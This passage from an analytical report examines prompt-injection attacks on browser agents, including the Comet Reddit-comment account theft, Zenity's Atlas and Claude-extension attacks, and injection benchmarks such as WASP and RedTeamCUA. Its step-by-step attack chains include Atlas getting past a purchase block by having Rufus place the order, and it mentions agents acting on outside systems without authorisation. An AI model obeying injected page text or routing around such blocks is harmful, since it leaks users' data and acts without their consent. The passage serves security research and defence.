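PRO-CUA gained most on WebVoyager, the benchmark most like its training tasks. On Online-Mind2Web it did no better than the method that rewards matching actions. With both methods limited to pages from successful attempts, the process reward model's lead on WebVoyager shrank from 7.7 points to about 2. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the extra pages from unsuccessful attempts, and less from better verdicts.

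The judge didn't need to be especially strict. GPT-5-mini accepted about half of the proposed actions and the small Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70%, but agents trained with either judge performed about equally well. The update compares actions proposed for the same page, so a judge that is lenient on all of them does little harm.

Wan and colleagues also tried giving each step its own reward, and the effect ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 10.3. Their version compared steps from different points in different attempts, whereas PRO-CUA compares alternatives on the same page. That may explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested the two designs side by side.

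None of these figures can be compared directly with OpenWebRL's 67.0%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open predecessor of UI-TARS-2, scores 31.3% on Online-Mind2Web in Yang and colleagues' comparison but 14.6% in He and colleagues'. The two comparisons use different step limits and judges, and exclude different sites.

### Slow pages, blocked agents and lasting effects

Live training is slow because the agent spends much of its time waiting for pages. In a simple system, all browsers move in step, so the fast ones wait for the slowest. *WebGym* lets each browser continue as soon as its page is ready. With 64 processors, this cut the time for 1,800 attempts from 264 minutes to 49. SeekJudge starts judging while the desktop is still carrying out an action, which reduced the time per round of actions from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. PRO-CUA avoids some of the waiting because the harness never executes the actions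 it grades.

Many sites also block automated visitors. In May 2026, He and colleagues excluded 28 websites, including Reddit, FedEx and Target, because of human-verification tests, refused access or other faults. WebGym keeps a list of sites that refuse access and avoids them in later training. In a review of 100 failed OpenWebRL attempts, 51 failed because of access or environment problems. These failures occurred even though Yang and colleagues used a paid browser service that solves human-verification tests to obtain their official scores.

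A block can also cause training to penalise correct actions. Suppose all eight attempts at a task would have succeeded, but the site blocks two of them. Under group-relative optimisation, every step of the two blocked attempts gets an advantage of −1.73. Random blocks average out over many tasks. But if a site blocks agents because of how they behave, RL will favour whatever behaviour gets past the block. OpenWebRL's harness records whether an attempt ended because of the model or the environment, which helps researchers find such cases.

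Researchers can restore a virtual machine from a snapshot after an agent deletes a file, but they can't restore a live website they don't control after an agent posts a comment, sends a message or cancels a booking. RL makes this problem worse because it needs several attempts at each task, and some of them have to fail. Even eight successful attempts to order a window blind would produce eight orders. OpenWebRL runs each browser in its own sandbox, which keeps a crash or a stale login from affecting other attempts but doesn't undo anything the agent has submitted to the site.

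InfoQ (2025) reported that Operator hands control to the user for passwords and refuses some high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions. These limits protect users of the finished product, but no user watches each step during training, so developers have to either choose read-only tasks or block purchases and messages in the harness. The WebGPT paper had already warned about training agents with access to web forms. In 2026, AI laboratories paused some of their training after agents acted on outside systems without authorisation.

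## The Comet attack and later attacks on browser agents in use

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that works with any account the user is logged in to. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, showed that a comment on Reddit could make this agent give away the user's Perplexity account. Brave is a rival browser company that was building a similar agent. The attack works like the hostile shop review described earlier, except that this agent could also open the user's email.

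### From a summary to a stolen account

The user opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment contains instructions hidden by a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks it. The user does nothing more. Each later step depends on an assumption that no longer holds.

| Step | What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker posts the comment. | A stranger's comment can affect only the people who read it. |
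| 2 | The user asks for a summary. | An agent that has to summarise a page will only read it. |
| 3 | Comet passes part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. | The model can tell the user's words from a stranger's. |
| 4 | The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address. | Text on one website can't reach the user's data on another. |
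| 5 | The agent starts a new login with that address, and Perplexity emails a one-time code. | Only the owner of an account acts from inside the owner's browser. |
| 6 | The agent opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code. | A code sent to an inbox stays with the inbox's owner. |
| 7 | The agent posts the address and the code as a reply to the comment. | Nothing appears under the user's name unless the user decides to post it. |

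The attacker reads the reply and can then log in to the account.

Browsers normally prevent step 4 with the same-origin policy, which stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. The policy didn't help here because the agent opened each site as the user would, with the user's own logins, rather than through a script from Reddit. Its visits to Perplexity and Gmail therefore looked ordinary to those sites.

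The attack would have stopped at step 4 if the summary function had no access to other sites, or at step 7 if posting had required confirmation. Both changes are fairly simple, and Chaikin and Sahib recommend restrictions of both kinds. They also want browsers to mark page text as untrusted, but they warn that a model may still propose unsafe actions after reading such text, so the browser must also check those actions.

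Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. According to Brave's timeline, Perplexity acknowledged it and applied a first fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. The attack appeared to be patched on 13 August, and Brave published its report on 20 August. Further tests after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. This account comes from Brave, a competitor of Perplexity, and its report includes no statement from Perplexity.

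### A puzzle page and a planted comment

In June 2026, LayerX described an attack that uses a game to steal login credentials. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page, and the puzzle rewards wrong answers to simple sums. In the last stage, the agent has to open another address on the same site and copy some text. That address redirects to a code repository in the user's work GitHub account. The agent copies the credentials from a file there and submits them to the page to win the game.

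The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI's browser), Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX ran it in a controlled environment and lists no real victims.

LayerX attributes the result to the agent applying the game's rules instead of its safety rules when it believes it is playing a game. But the redirect could also explain the result, because the agent may not have noticed that it had left the game. LayerX does not report testing the redirect without the puzzle, which would have separated the two causes. It also does not say how many attempts it made on each product.

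Zenity Labs' attacks begin with more ordinary requests. In *Grand Theft Atlas*, published in August 2026, a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post sends the agent to the attacker's website, which presents further steps as part of the sign-up. Atlas then opens WhatsApp in the browser and sends a phishing message from the user's account to every contact.

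In a second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It could not press the final purchase button, so it prompted Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did.

Zenity Labs distinguishes between soft and hard boundaries. A soft boundary is a judgement, by a classifier or by the model itself, about whether something looks acceptable. In the WhatsApp attack, the researchers got past all four of the soft boundaries they met in Atlas. A hard boundary is a fixed limit in the software, such as the block on the purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to break that block and failed, but it didn't cover purchases made through Rufus.

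One of the four soft boundaries was a rule that Atlas should ask the user before sending a message. Brave's team had recommended such confirmations, and says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of its recommendations for Atlas. But this rule was an instruction in the model's prompt, and Zenity's page led the model to act as if the user had already agreed. A confirmation that the browser enforces outside the model would not have this weakness.

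The attack in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* arrives by email. The user asks Claude to summarise the latest messages, and one of them contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them and runs the attacker's program inside the user's browser. In the demonstrations, such programs copied the user's Gmail inbox, shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, and used login codes sent by email to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. The user still gets the summary, so nothing appears to have gone wrong.

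Claude's "ask before acting" mode did not prevent this. The tool that runs code did not need approval for each site, and in the Drive attack the user approved a reasonable-looking plan that included access to Drive. A confirmation protects a user only if it clearly shows what the agent is about to do.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls both Zenity attacks "zero-click" because the victim never has to click on anything hostile. The victim still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the attacker's text. An attacker can email a chosen person and wait for them to ask the agent to summarise their inbox. This is easier to arrange than LayerX's attack, where the user has to visit the attacker's page and ask the agent to play.

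### Fixes, refusals and silence

| Product and attack | Reported | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | 25 July 2025 | Partly fixed, according to Brave |
| Comet, puzzle page | 20 October 2025 | "Closed / ignored" |
| Atlas, puzzle page | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, puzzle page | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension, puzzle page | 26 January 2026 | "Patch failed" |
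| Claude extension, hostile email | 27 December 2025 and 12 January 2026 | Reports closed, no fix |
| Atlas, comment on X | 11 January 2026 | Acknowledged on 17 February, no fix |

These statuses come from the researchers who found the flaws, and the vendors might describe some of them differently. LayerX gives no date for OpenAI's fix, so it is unclear whether Atlas already had it when Zenity reported its own attacks in January.

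Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "Informative". HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the second as a duplicate, and Anthropic said it was not eligible for its disclosure programme. In August, Zenity Labs wrote that the vulnerabilities were still there. Anthropic lists safeguards for the extension, including blocked sites, confirmations for certain high-risk actions, and an automatic check of each action when Claude works on its own. Zenity doesn't mention the automatic check in its post, so its demonstration is weak evidence about how well that check works.

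OpenAI said in December 2025 that some of these attack methods would probably persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. It did not patch Atlas against Zenity's attacks, and it scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, days after Zenity's report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), the agent's browsing functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, so closing Atlas did not remove this kind of agent.

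Zenity also reported attacks on Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. Some vendors issued patches, while others described the behaviour as intended, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Patches can be too narrow. After Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the user's computer, the researchers got around the block twice, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

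### How far the demonstrations go

LayerX and Zenity both sell security products. Akamai, an internet-security company, has acquired LayerX, and Zenity's overview of its attacks ends with an invitation to book a sales demo. Both companies therefore have a reason to publish attacks that worked and say little about attempts that failed. Their demonstrations are good evidence that these attacks are possible, but they don't show how often the attacks would succeed or how often anyone tries them outside a laboratory.

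University researchers have found related weaknesses, so the companies are less likely to have invented or greatly exaggerated the problem. A University of Washington team showed that a website could use Atlas to steal information from another site embedded in it. The team also found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension and Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

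Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found a way to mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose a model $M$ receives instructions $I$, trusted data $T$ and untrusted data $U$, and the attacker adds text $A$ to $U$. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if $A$ were part of its instructions:

$$M(I,\ T,\ U + A) \approx M(I + A,\ T,\ U)$$

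In what they call agent data injection, it behaves as if $A$ were part of the trusted data:

$$M(I,\ T,\ U + A) \approx M(I,\ T + A,\ U)$$

On a shopping site, the trusted data includes the harness's list of numbered buttons and links. A reviewer can write text that resembles an entry in that list. The agent then clicks on an element the reviewer chose, while still trying to do what the user asked. Choi and colleagues demonstrated such clicks with Claude's extension, Google's Antigravity and the browser agent Nanobrowser.

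Data injections can get past defences that try to separate instructions from data, because the attacker's text doesn't have to pass for an instruction. In controlled tests of advanced defences, ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while data injections succeeded up to 50% of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

### What the attacker gains

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies attacks by how data moves between zones with different levels of trust, such as the chat with the user and the open web. That helps a developer find the missing barrier. A user who has to repair the damage needs to know what the attacker got:

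- Leaked data includes the login code in the Comet attack, the GitHub credentials in LayerX's puzzle and the Gmail inbox in Zenity's. The user can replace a password but can't take back emails that someone has copied.
- Unauthorised actions include the WhatsApp messages and the Amazon order. Other people may suffer the harm, since every WhatsApp contact received a phishing message from someone they knew.
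- Changed content means that the agent gives the user, or another system, an answer that the attacker influenced. Zenity steered agents towards recommendations that the attacker had chosen.
- Lasting influence means that the attacker's text affects later sessions. In October 2025, LayerX found a way to plant malicious instructions in ChatGPT's memory through Atlas, according to Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025).

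Zenity made an attack persist in another way, by planting false entries in the browser's history. Agents that later read the history treated these entries as facts about the user. The entries stay until the user clears the history, so leaving the hostile page doesn't end the attack. In the demonstrations, the false entries led Gemini to delete live servers in an Amazon cloud account and Atlas to give the attacker access to a private GitHub repository.

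Many attacks fall under more than one heading. In the Comet case, the agent leaked a login code by posting a public reply on Reddit, which was itself an unauthorised action. Sharing the Google Drive files was also an unauthorised action, and it gives the attacker access that lasts after the user changes the password. To end that access, the user has to find and remove the sharing permission on every file.

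### Injections found on public websites

In April 2026, Google published a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. The search had three stages:

1. A program looked for phrases that often occur in injections.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for, and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
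3. People reviewed the results.

The later stages were needed because most passages with such phrases came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Other injections were meant to keep AI agents away. One site sent them to a page that never stops loading, probably to waste their resources.

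Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and they were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers published in 2025. Some other sites had commands meant to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google considered these unlikely to work. Most of the people behind these attempts seemed to be experimenting or joking.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences between the monthly snapshots. The archive leaves out most social media, including X, where Zenity placed its comment, and the search could have missed injections with unusual wording. The results are therefore better evidence of what people were trying on ordinary websites than of how many injections exist.

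Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported injections it had found in its own monitoring data. They include what it calls its first observed attempt to get around an AI system that reviews advertisements. If such an attempt works, a misleading advertisement could reach people who have never used a browser agent. Unit 42 published the findings on 3 March 2026 and described 22 techniques for building injections, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The attackers' aims ranged from minor disruption to destroying data, according to OffSeq's summary, *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*.

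A malicious instruction on a live page is evidence that someone tried to influence an AI system. Showing harm would also require evidence that an agent read and followed the instruction, and that someone lost data or money as a result. Google's report documents attempts but identifies no victims. In the advertising case, the evidence would have to include the reviewing system's decision and what happened to the advertisement afterwards.

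Many of these instructions also come from website owners defending their sites, so a count of all injections would greatly overstate the number of attempted thefts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) describes interference through prompts as a growing source of tension between AI-driven automation and the sites it uses.

The risk to users depends on three quantities. If an agent reads $n$ pages, a share $p$ of them contain a working attack aimed at that kind of agent, and the agent carries out such an attack with probability $q$, then the expected number of successful attacks is

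$$n \cdot p \cdot q$$

Controlled tests can estimate $q$. Scans of the web are a first step towards $p$, but Google's figures don't give a value for it. Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is one in a million and $q$ is 5%. An agent that reads 1,000 pages a month would then suffer 0.00005 successful attacks a month. That is negligible for one user, but across ten million users it would be about 500 a month.

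This calculation covers only attacks that an agent comes across by chance. An attacker who emails a specific person doesn't have to wait for that person's agent to find a malicious page, and a scan of public websites wouldn't detect the email.

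## Injection tests built on WebArena and OSWorld

Researchers plant injections in the self-hosted websites of WebArena and VisualWebArena and in the virtual machines of OSWorld to measure how often agents that read an injection carry it out. A hijacked agent can delete a project or send private files to an attacker there without harming anyone. In the earliest tests, agents often began to follow an injection but seldom completed the attacker's task. Later agents complete it far more often, so users depend more on the agent recognising the attack.

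### An attacker with an ordinary account

WASP, which Evtimov and colleagues released in April 2025, uses VisualWebArena's forum and a copy of GitLab. The attacker has an ordinary account on each. They can write posts and comments on the forum, and open issues (public reports about a project) and write comments on GitLab. They can't change the layout of a page, create pop-ups, edit other people's comments or see inside the agent.

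Many earlier tests gave the attacker control of the whole page. Evtimov and colleagues object that someone who controls a shop's payment form can already collect every customer's card number without hijacking an agent.

WASP's test cases combine three things:

- There are 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum. They include deleting the user's project, making the attacker an owner of it, changing the email address on the user's account and sending a phishing message.
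- Each site has two harmless user tasks, such as commenting on an issue or upvoting a post.
- The attacker delivers the instruction in one of two ways. It either appears in full in the post, or sits inside the address of a link. The second way suits agents that keep no record of earlier pages but always see the current address.

This makes $21 \times 2 \times 2 = 84$ cases. The attacker goals need several correct steps, while the user tasks are easy.

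In the main tests, the attacker knows the user's task and presents the hostile step as a condition for completing it. A real attacker would usually have to guess the task. Evtimov and colleagues also tried a generic text on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with agent instructions that included a warning about injections. The agent began to follow the attacker in 32.1% of cases, down from 50.0%, and completed the attacker's goal in none, down from 3.6%.

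### Attacks begun and attacks completed

A program checks the site at the end of each run to see whether the attacker's goal holds. For the partial rate, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the injection diverted it. These are the results without a warning in the prompt:

| Agent and observation | Began the attack | Completed it | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
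| OpenAI o1, page text | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o, numbered screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, page text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |

Across all the set-ups, including those with defences, the partial rate ranged from 16.7% to 85.7% and the complete rate from 0% to 16.7%. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on tricking web agents, cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which is the range of the partial rate. Reading 86% as the share of attacks that did damage would overstate the highest complete rate about fivefold.

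Two runs show the difference. In one, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a post. The agent followed a link in the post to the account settings, replaced the user's email address with the attacker's and saved the change. In the other, the user wanted the agent to comment on a GitLab issue. The agent opened the settings page that the attacker had named, then lost track of the hostile instruction and went back to the user's task. By then it no longer knew which issue to comment on, so it completed neither the attacker's task nor the user's.

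Evtimov and colleagues call this protection "security through incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions on one user task paired with each of the 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Later it often clicked on something irrelevant, even when it was still reasoning toward the attacker's goal. They concluded that the agents' limited ability held the attacks back more than any weakness in the attacks did, and that more capable agents could therefore be more dangerous.

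WASP's own figures only partly support this. The strongest evidence is o1, which did best on ordinary WebArena tasks from the same two sites (21%) and also completed the most attacks. But GPT-4o, reading page text, completed 19% of the ordinary tasks and only one attack, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 2% of the ordinary tasks and five attacks. Claude's harness made it log in and find each page by itself, which lowered its ordinary score. With so few completed attacks, differences in harness could easily hide an effect of ability or create the appearance of one.

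### From a forum comment to the user's files

WASP's attacks stay inside a website. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects an OSWorld virtual machine to three self-hosted sites (WebArena's forum, a file-sharing service and a team chat), so text on a web page can lead to damage on the desktop. In one case, a user sends the agent to a forum for instructions on installing a program. A comment there mixes real installation steps with an order to delete a system folder, described as necessary.

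As in WASP, the attacker can write only where ordinary users can. The test pairs 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals. Each pair comes in four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the injection can use plain language or code, for a total of 864 cases. The attacker may want to send the user's private files elsewhere, delete or alter data, or make the computer unusable, for example by filling its disk.

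Liao and colleagues start most runs on the page that contains the injection. Otherwise an agent that can't find the page would look safe. They run each case three times and count the attack as successful if it works at least once.

| Agent | Tried to carry out the attack | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
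| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with an attentive user | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator pauses before critical actions and when it suspects an injection. The last row shows the attack success rate if the user stops the attack whenever a pause allows it. The rate is four times as high in the row above, where the user always tells the agent to continue. Much of Operator's apparent safety therefore depends on the user stepping in.

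No agent sent the user's files out through the forum or the file-sharing service, though GPT-4o tried to in 88% of the forum cases. An agent can delete a file with a single command, but to steal one it has to find the file, copy its contents and post them in the right place. Theft worked more often through the team chat, in up to a third of cases, probably because sending a message takes fewer steps. Liao and colleagues also suspect that agents trust a direct message more than a public comment.

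### Whether ability raises the risk

The chance that an attack succeeds is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \cdot P(\text{follow} \mid \text{reach}) \cdot P(\text{finish} \mid \text{follow})$$

For an attack to succeed, the agent has to reach the injection, follow it and then finish the attacker's task. A more capable agent should be better at reaching the injection and finishing the task. Whether it follows the injection depends on whether it recognises the injection and ignores it.

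Liao and colleagues tested newer agents on 50 high-risk cases, this time from the normal start of the task. They reviewed by hand how each case ended, and their counts make it possible to estimate all three probabilities for four Claude models:

| Claude model | Reached the injection | Followed it | Finished the attack | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
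| Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

Up to Opus 4.5, the results fit the warning from WASP. Opus 4.5 reached the injection and finished the attack more reliably than Sonnet 3.7, but it was hardly better at resisting, so the success rate rose from 50% to 83%. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 came in between, at 60%, but ten of its runs ended abruptly, which makes its three probabilities hard to estimate.)

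Opus 4.6 was more capable still, but the attack success rate against it fell back to 50%. It reached every injection and finished every attack it followed, so incompetence no longer protected the user. But in 25 of the 50 cases it identified the injection in its reasoning and kept to the user's task, which Opus 4.5 had done in three.

Greater ability therefore removes an accidental protection, but the overall risk rises only if resistance doesn't improve enough to compensate. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with injected page elements, which suggests that resistance can improve a lot, though they tested different attacks.

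The 83% for Opus 4.5 comes from the 50 cases that had worked best against earlier agents, which Liao and colleagues selected from the full set of 864, so it does not estimate how often the model would fail on the full set. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on the hostile page, the attacks succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 42.9% of the full set. The selection does not obviously favour Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.5, since neither was used to choose the cases, and the 33-point gap between them is too large to attribute to chance. However, all the injections follow one general pattern, with a conspicuous claim of importance at the beginning. Opus 4.6 may have learned to recognise that pattern without becoming equally resistant to subtler attacks.

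### Who bears the harm in a shop

A success rate also doesn't show whom an attack harms. StakeBench, a test that Wang and colleagues built from hostile reviews in WebArena's shop, sorts its attacks by victim. Attacks on users include unwanted purchases, altered orders and leaked personal details. Attacks on sellers include distorted ratings, malicious cancellations and inflated orders. Attacks on the platform include imitating its official notices, getting an agent to skip a required procedure and trapping an agent in a loop.

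The benchmark has 22 attack templates, 13 of which place the injection on a page. The other nine change the user's own request and serve as a comparison. Applying the templates to 12 product categories gives 264 cases. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times with each combination of harness (Nanobrowser or Browser Use) and model (GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash), for a total of 3,168 runs. Injections on the page succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the combination.

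That range depends on both the model and the harness. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 points in Nanobrowser but by less than one point in Browser Use. A model's result in one harness may not carry over to another, so a developer has to test the whole agent.

| Victim | Harness | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Nanobrowser | 49.5% | 18.5% |
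| User | Browser Use | 50.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | Nanobrowser | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Seller | Browser Use | 56.7% | 38.7% |

These figures give a lower limit on the share of attacks that a user would struggle to notice. If 49.5% of runs contained a successful attack and 18.5% disrupted the task, then at least 31% contained a successful attack that left the task intact. For attacks on sellers, the same subtraction gives at least 25% in Nanobrowser and 18% in Browser Use. A seller who loses a sale this way may be even less likely to find out, because the seller never sees the agent's run.

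When Wang and colleagues designed the test, they assigned at least one kind of platform harm to every template aimed at a user or a seller. Their finding that platform harm is a nearly universal by-product of the other attacks therefore reflects how they classify harm, and is not independent evidence about what agents do.

An attack works best when it resembles the user's request. When the attacker's product was in the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 79.2% of Nanobrowser runs and 70.8% of Browser Use runs. For a product from another category, the rates dropped to 27.8% and 30.6%. A shopper's agent is allowed to choose among similar products, so an attacker's recommendation of one looks like ordinary advice.

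Some agents also compare a review with its star rating. When Wang and colleagues paired a hostile negative review with a high rating, the attack success rate against GPT-5 fell from 55.6% to 19.4%. Gemini did not use the contradiction, and the rate against it stayed at 86.1%. Comparing the two gives little protection in practice, because the reviewer also chooses the rating.

### Injections on the screen and in pictures

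An agent that works from screenshots doesn't read a page's code, so an attacker has to put the instruction where the agent can see it. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim et al., 2025) tested this with 306 hostile pages on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message or an email on the other two. Agents that read HTML can also find the text in the page's code, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of images.

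Cao and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet both in Anthropic's computer-use harness, which relies on screenshots, and in Browser Use, which also reads the page's elements. These are the shares of attacks it completed:

| Site | Computer-use harness | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

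They credit the lower rates in the first column to Anthropic's protections. That may be partly right, but the two harnesses were tested on different cases. The cases for the computer-use harness involve the user's files or commands on the computer, while those for Browser Use stay in the browser. On Messenger, the first column has the higher rate, and on email the two rates are almost equal. The table shows how much an attack rate can vary for one model, but it doesn't show what causes the variation.

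The similarity between the user's task and the hostile one mattered here as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the hostile task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user asked just for a summary. An agent that is already writing messages can treat an instruction to send another as part of the user's task.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to an attack through the image alone. They offered an agent three packs of the same soft drink and added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular one, leaving the page's text unchanged. The rate at which the agent chose that pack rose from 10% to 76.7%, or to 23.3% when the pack also had a low rating. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but because it tested only one product, it provides little evidence of how often the attack would work.

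### Why the rates do not form one ranking

The tests differ even in what they let the attacker touch. Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SecureWebArena*, adapted sites from WebArena and VisualWebArena but let the attacker rewrite a page's code and add scripts. WASP rules out exactly this. The highest rates of completed attacks in the five tests come from very different conditions:

| Test | What the attacker controls | What the rate counts | Highest rate |
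|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Posts, comments and issues | Share of 84 cases | 16.7% |
| RedTeamCUA, full set | Comments, chat messages and shared files | Cases in which any of three runs succeeds | 66.2% |
| StakeBench, injections on the page | Reviews, ratings and product information | Share of all runs | 68.6% |
| VPI-Bench | Pop-ups, messages and emails | Average over three runs, for each site | 100% |
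| SecureWebArena | The page's code and layout | Share of 30 cases, for each kind of attack | 100% |

Where an injection appears can matter more than which model it targets. In SecureWebArena, pop-ups achieved the attacker's goal against GPT-5 in 96.7% of cases, compared with 36.7% for instructions in the page's text. The lowest success rate for pop-ups across nine models was 76.7%. Testing only text would miss most of the danger from a hostile page, while testing only pop-ups would overstate what an ordinary forum user can do.

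The agent's starting point has a similar effect. In one set of StakeBench purchases, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's home page and in 97.2% of those that began at the injected text. If the agent was equally easy to mislead in both, it reached the injection in only about 73% of the runs from the home page. An agent that shopped more reliably would reach the injected review more often, so it would look less secure in these runs even if it responded to the review in the same way.

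RedTeamCUA also runs each case three times and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 42.9% could therefore mean a per-run rate anywhere from 14.3%, if each successful attack worked only once, to 42.9%, if each worked every time. StakeBench counts every run separately, so its rates would be higher under RedTeamCUA's rule unless each case always had the same outcome. Counting any success makes sense for an attacker who can try again, but the per-run rate is a better guide to what happens when an agent reads a page once.

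All five tests use attacks that stay the same whatever the agent does. Wang and colleagues found in a survey that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated search to improve the hostile text, while benchmarks and defences still relied mainly on hand-written patterns. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security". An agent that resists the pattern in a benchmark may fail against an attacker who rewrites the text after each refusal.

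Some attacks unfold over several steps, each of which looks like a reasonable part of the user's task, and do harm only in combination. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapted such attacks to the agent's earlier responses and succeeded 66.7% of the time on RedTeamCUA's forum scenario, compared with 37.5% for the next best method. The scenario was the same, so the 29-point gap comes from the attack. A low success rate for a fixed attack therefore doesn't show that an agent would resist an adaptive one.

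All of these tests can count an attack as successful even if the agent fails the user's task. WASP reports the two results separately, which shows that an agent can look safest by completed attacks alone even when it has become easier to divert and much worse at its job. In a harness that marked web content as the least trusted part of its input, GPT-4o-mini completed no attacks, but it completed only 29.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 75.0% in the ordinary harness. It also began to follow the attacker in 53.6% of cases, up from 34.5%.

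## Training and filtering against injection at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their browser agents to resist injections, and both add software that checks pages or actions while the agent works. Both also use attackers that change the attack after each failure, whereas most of the tests described so far used fixed attacks. Anthropic has published attack success rates since August 2025, and they have fallen a lot, although the test also changed. OpenAI has described its method in some detail but has not published success rates.

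### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company looks for injections before outsiders find them. OpenAI used RL to train a language model to attack Atlas's browser agent. The attacker learns from its successes and failures, and a success means that the agent carries out a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer. The process forms a loop:

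1. While it is still reasoning, the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection. It repeats the simulation several times before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist.
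5. The attacker looks for weaknesses in the new version.

The record in step 2 is much more informative than a verdict of success or failure. It can show, for example, that the agent recognised the injection, or followed the first instruction and then got lost. Outside attackers can't see the agent's private reasoning, and OpenAI expects this access to help it find attacks before they do. The company says its own attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

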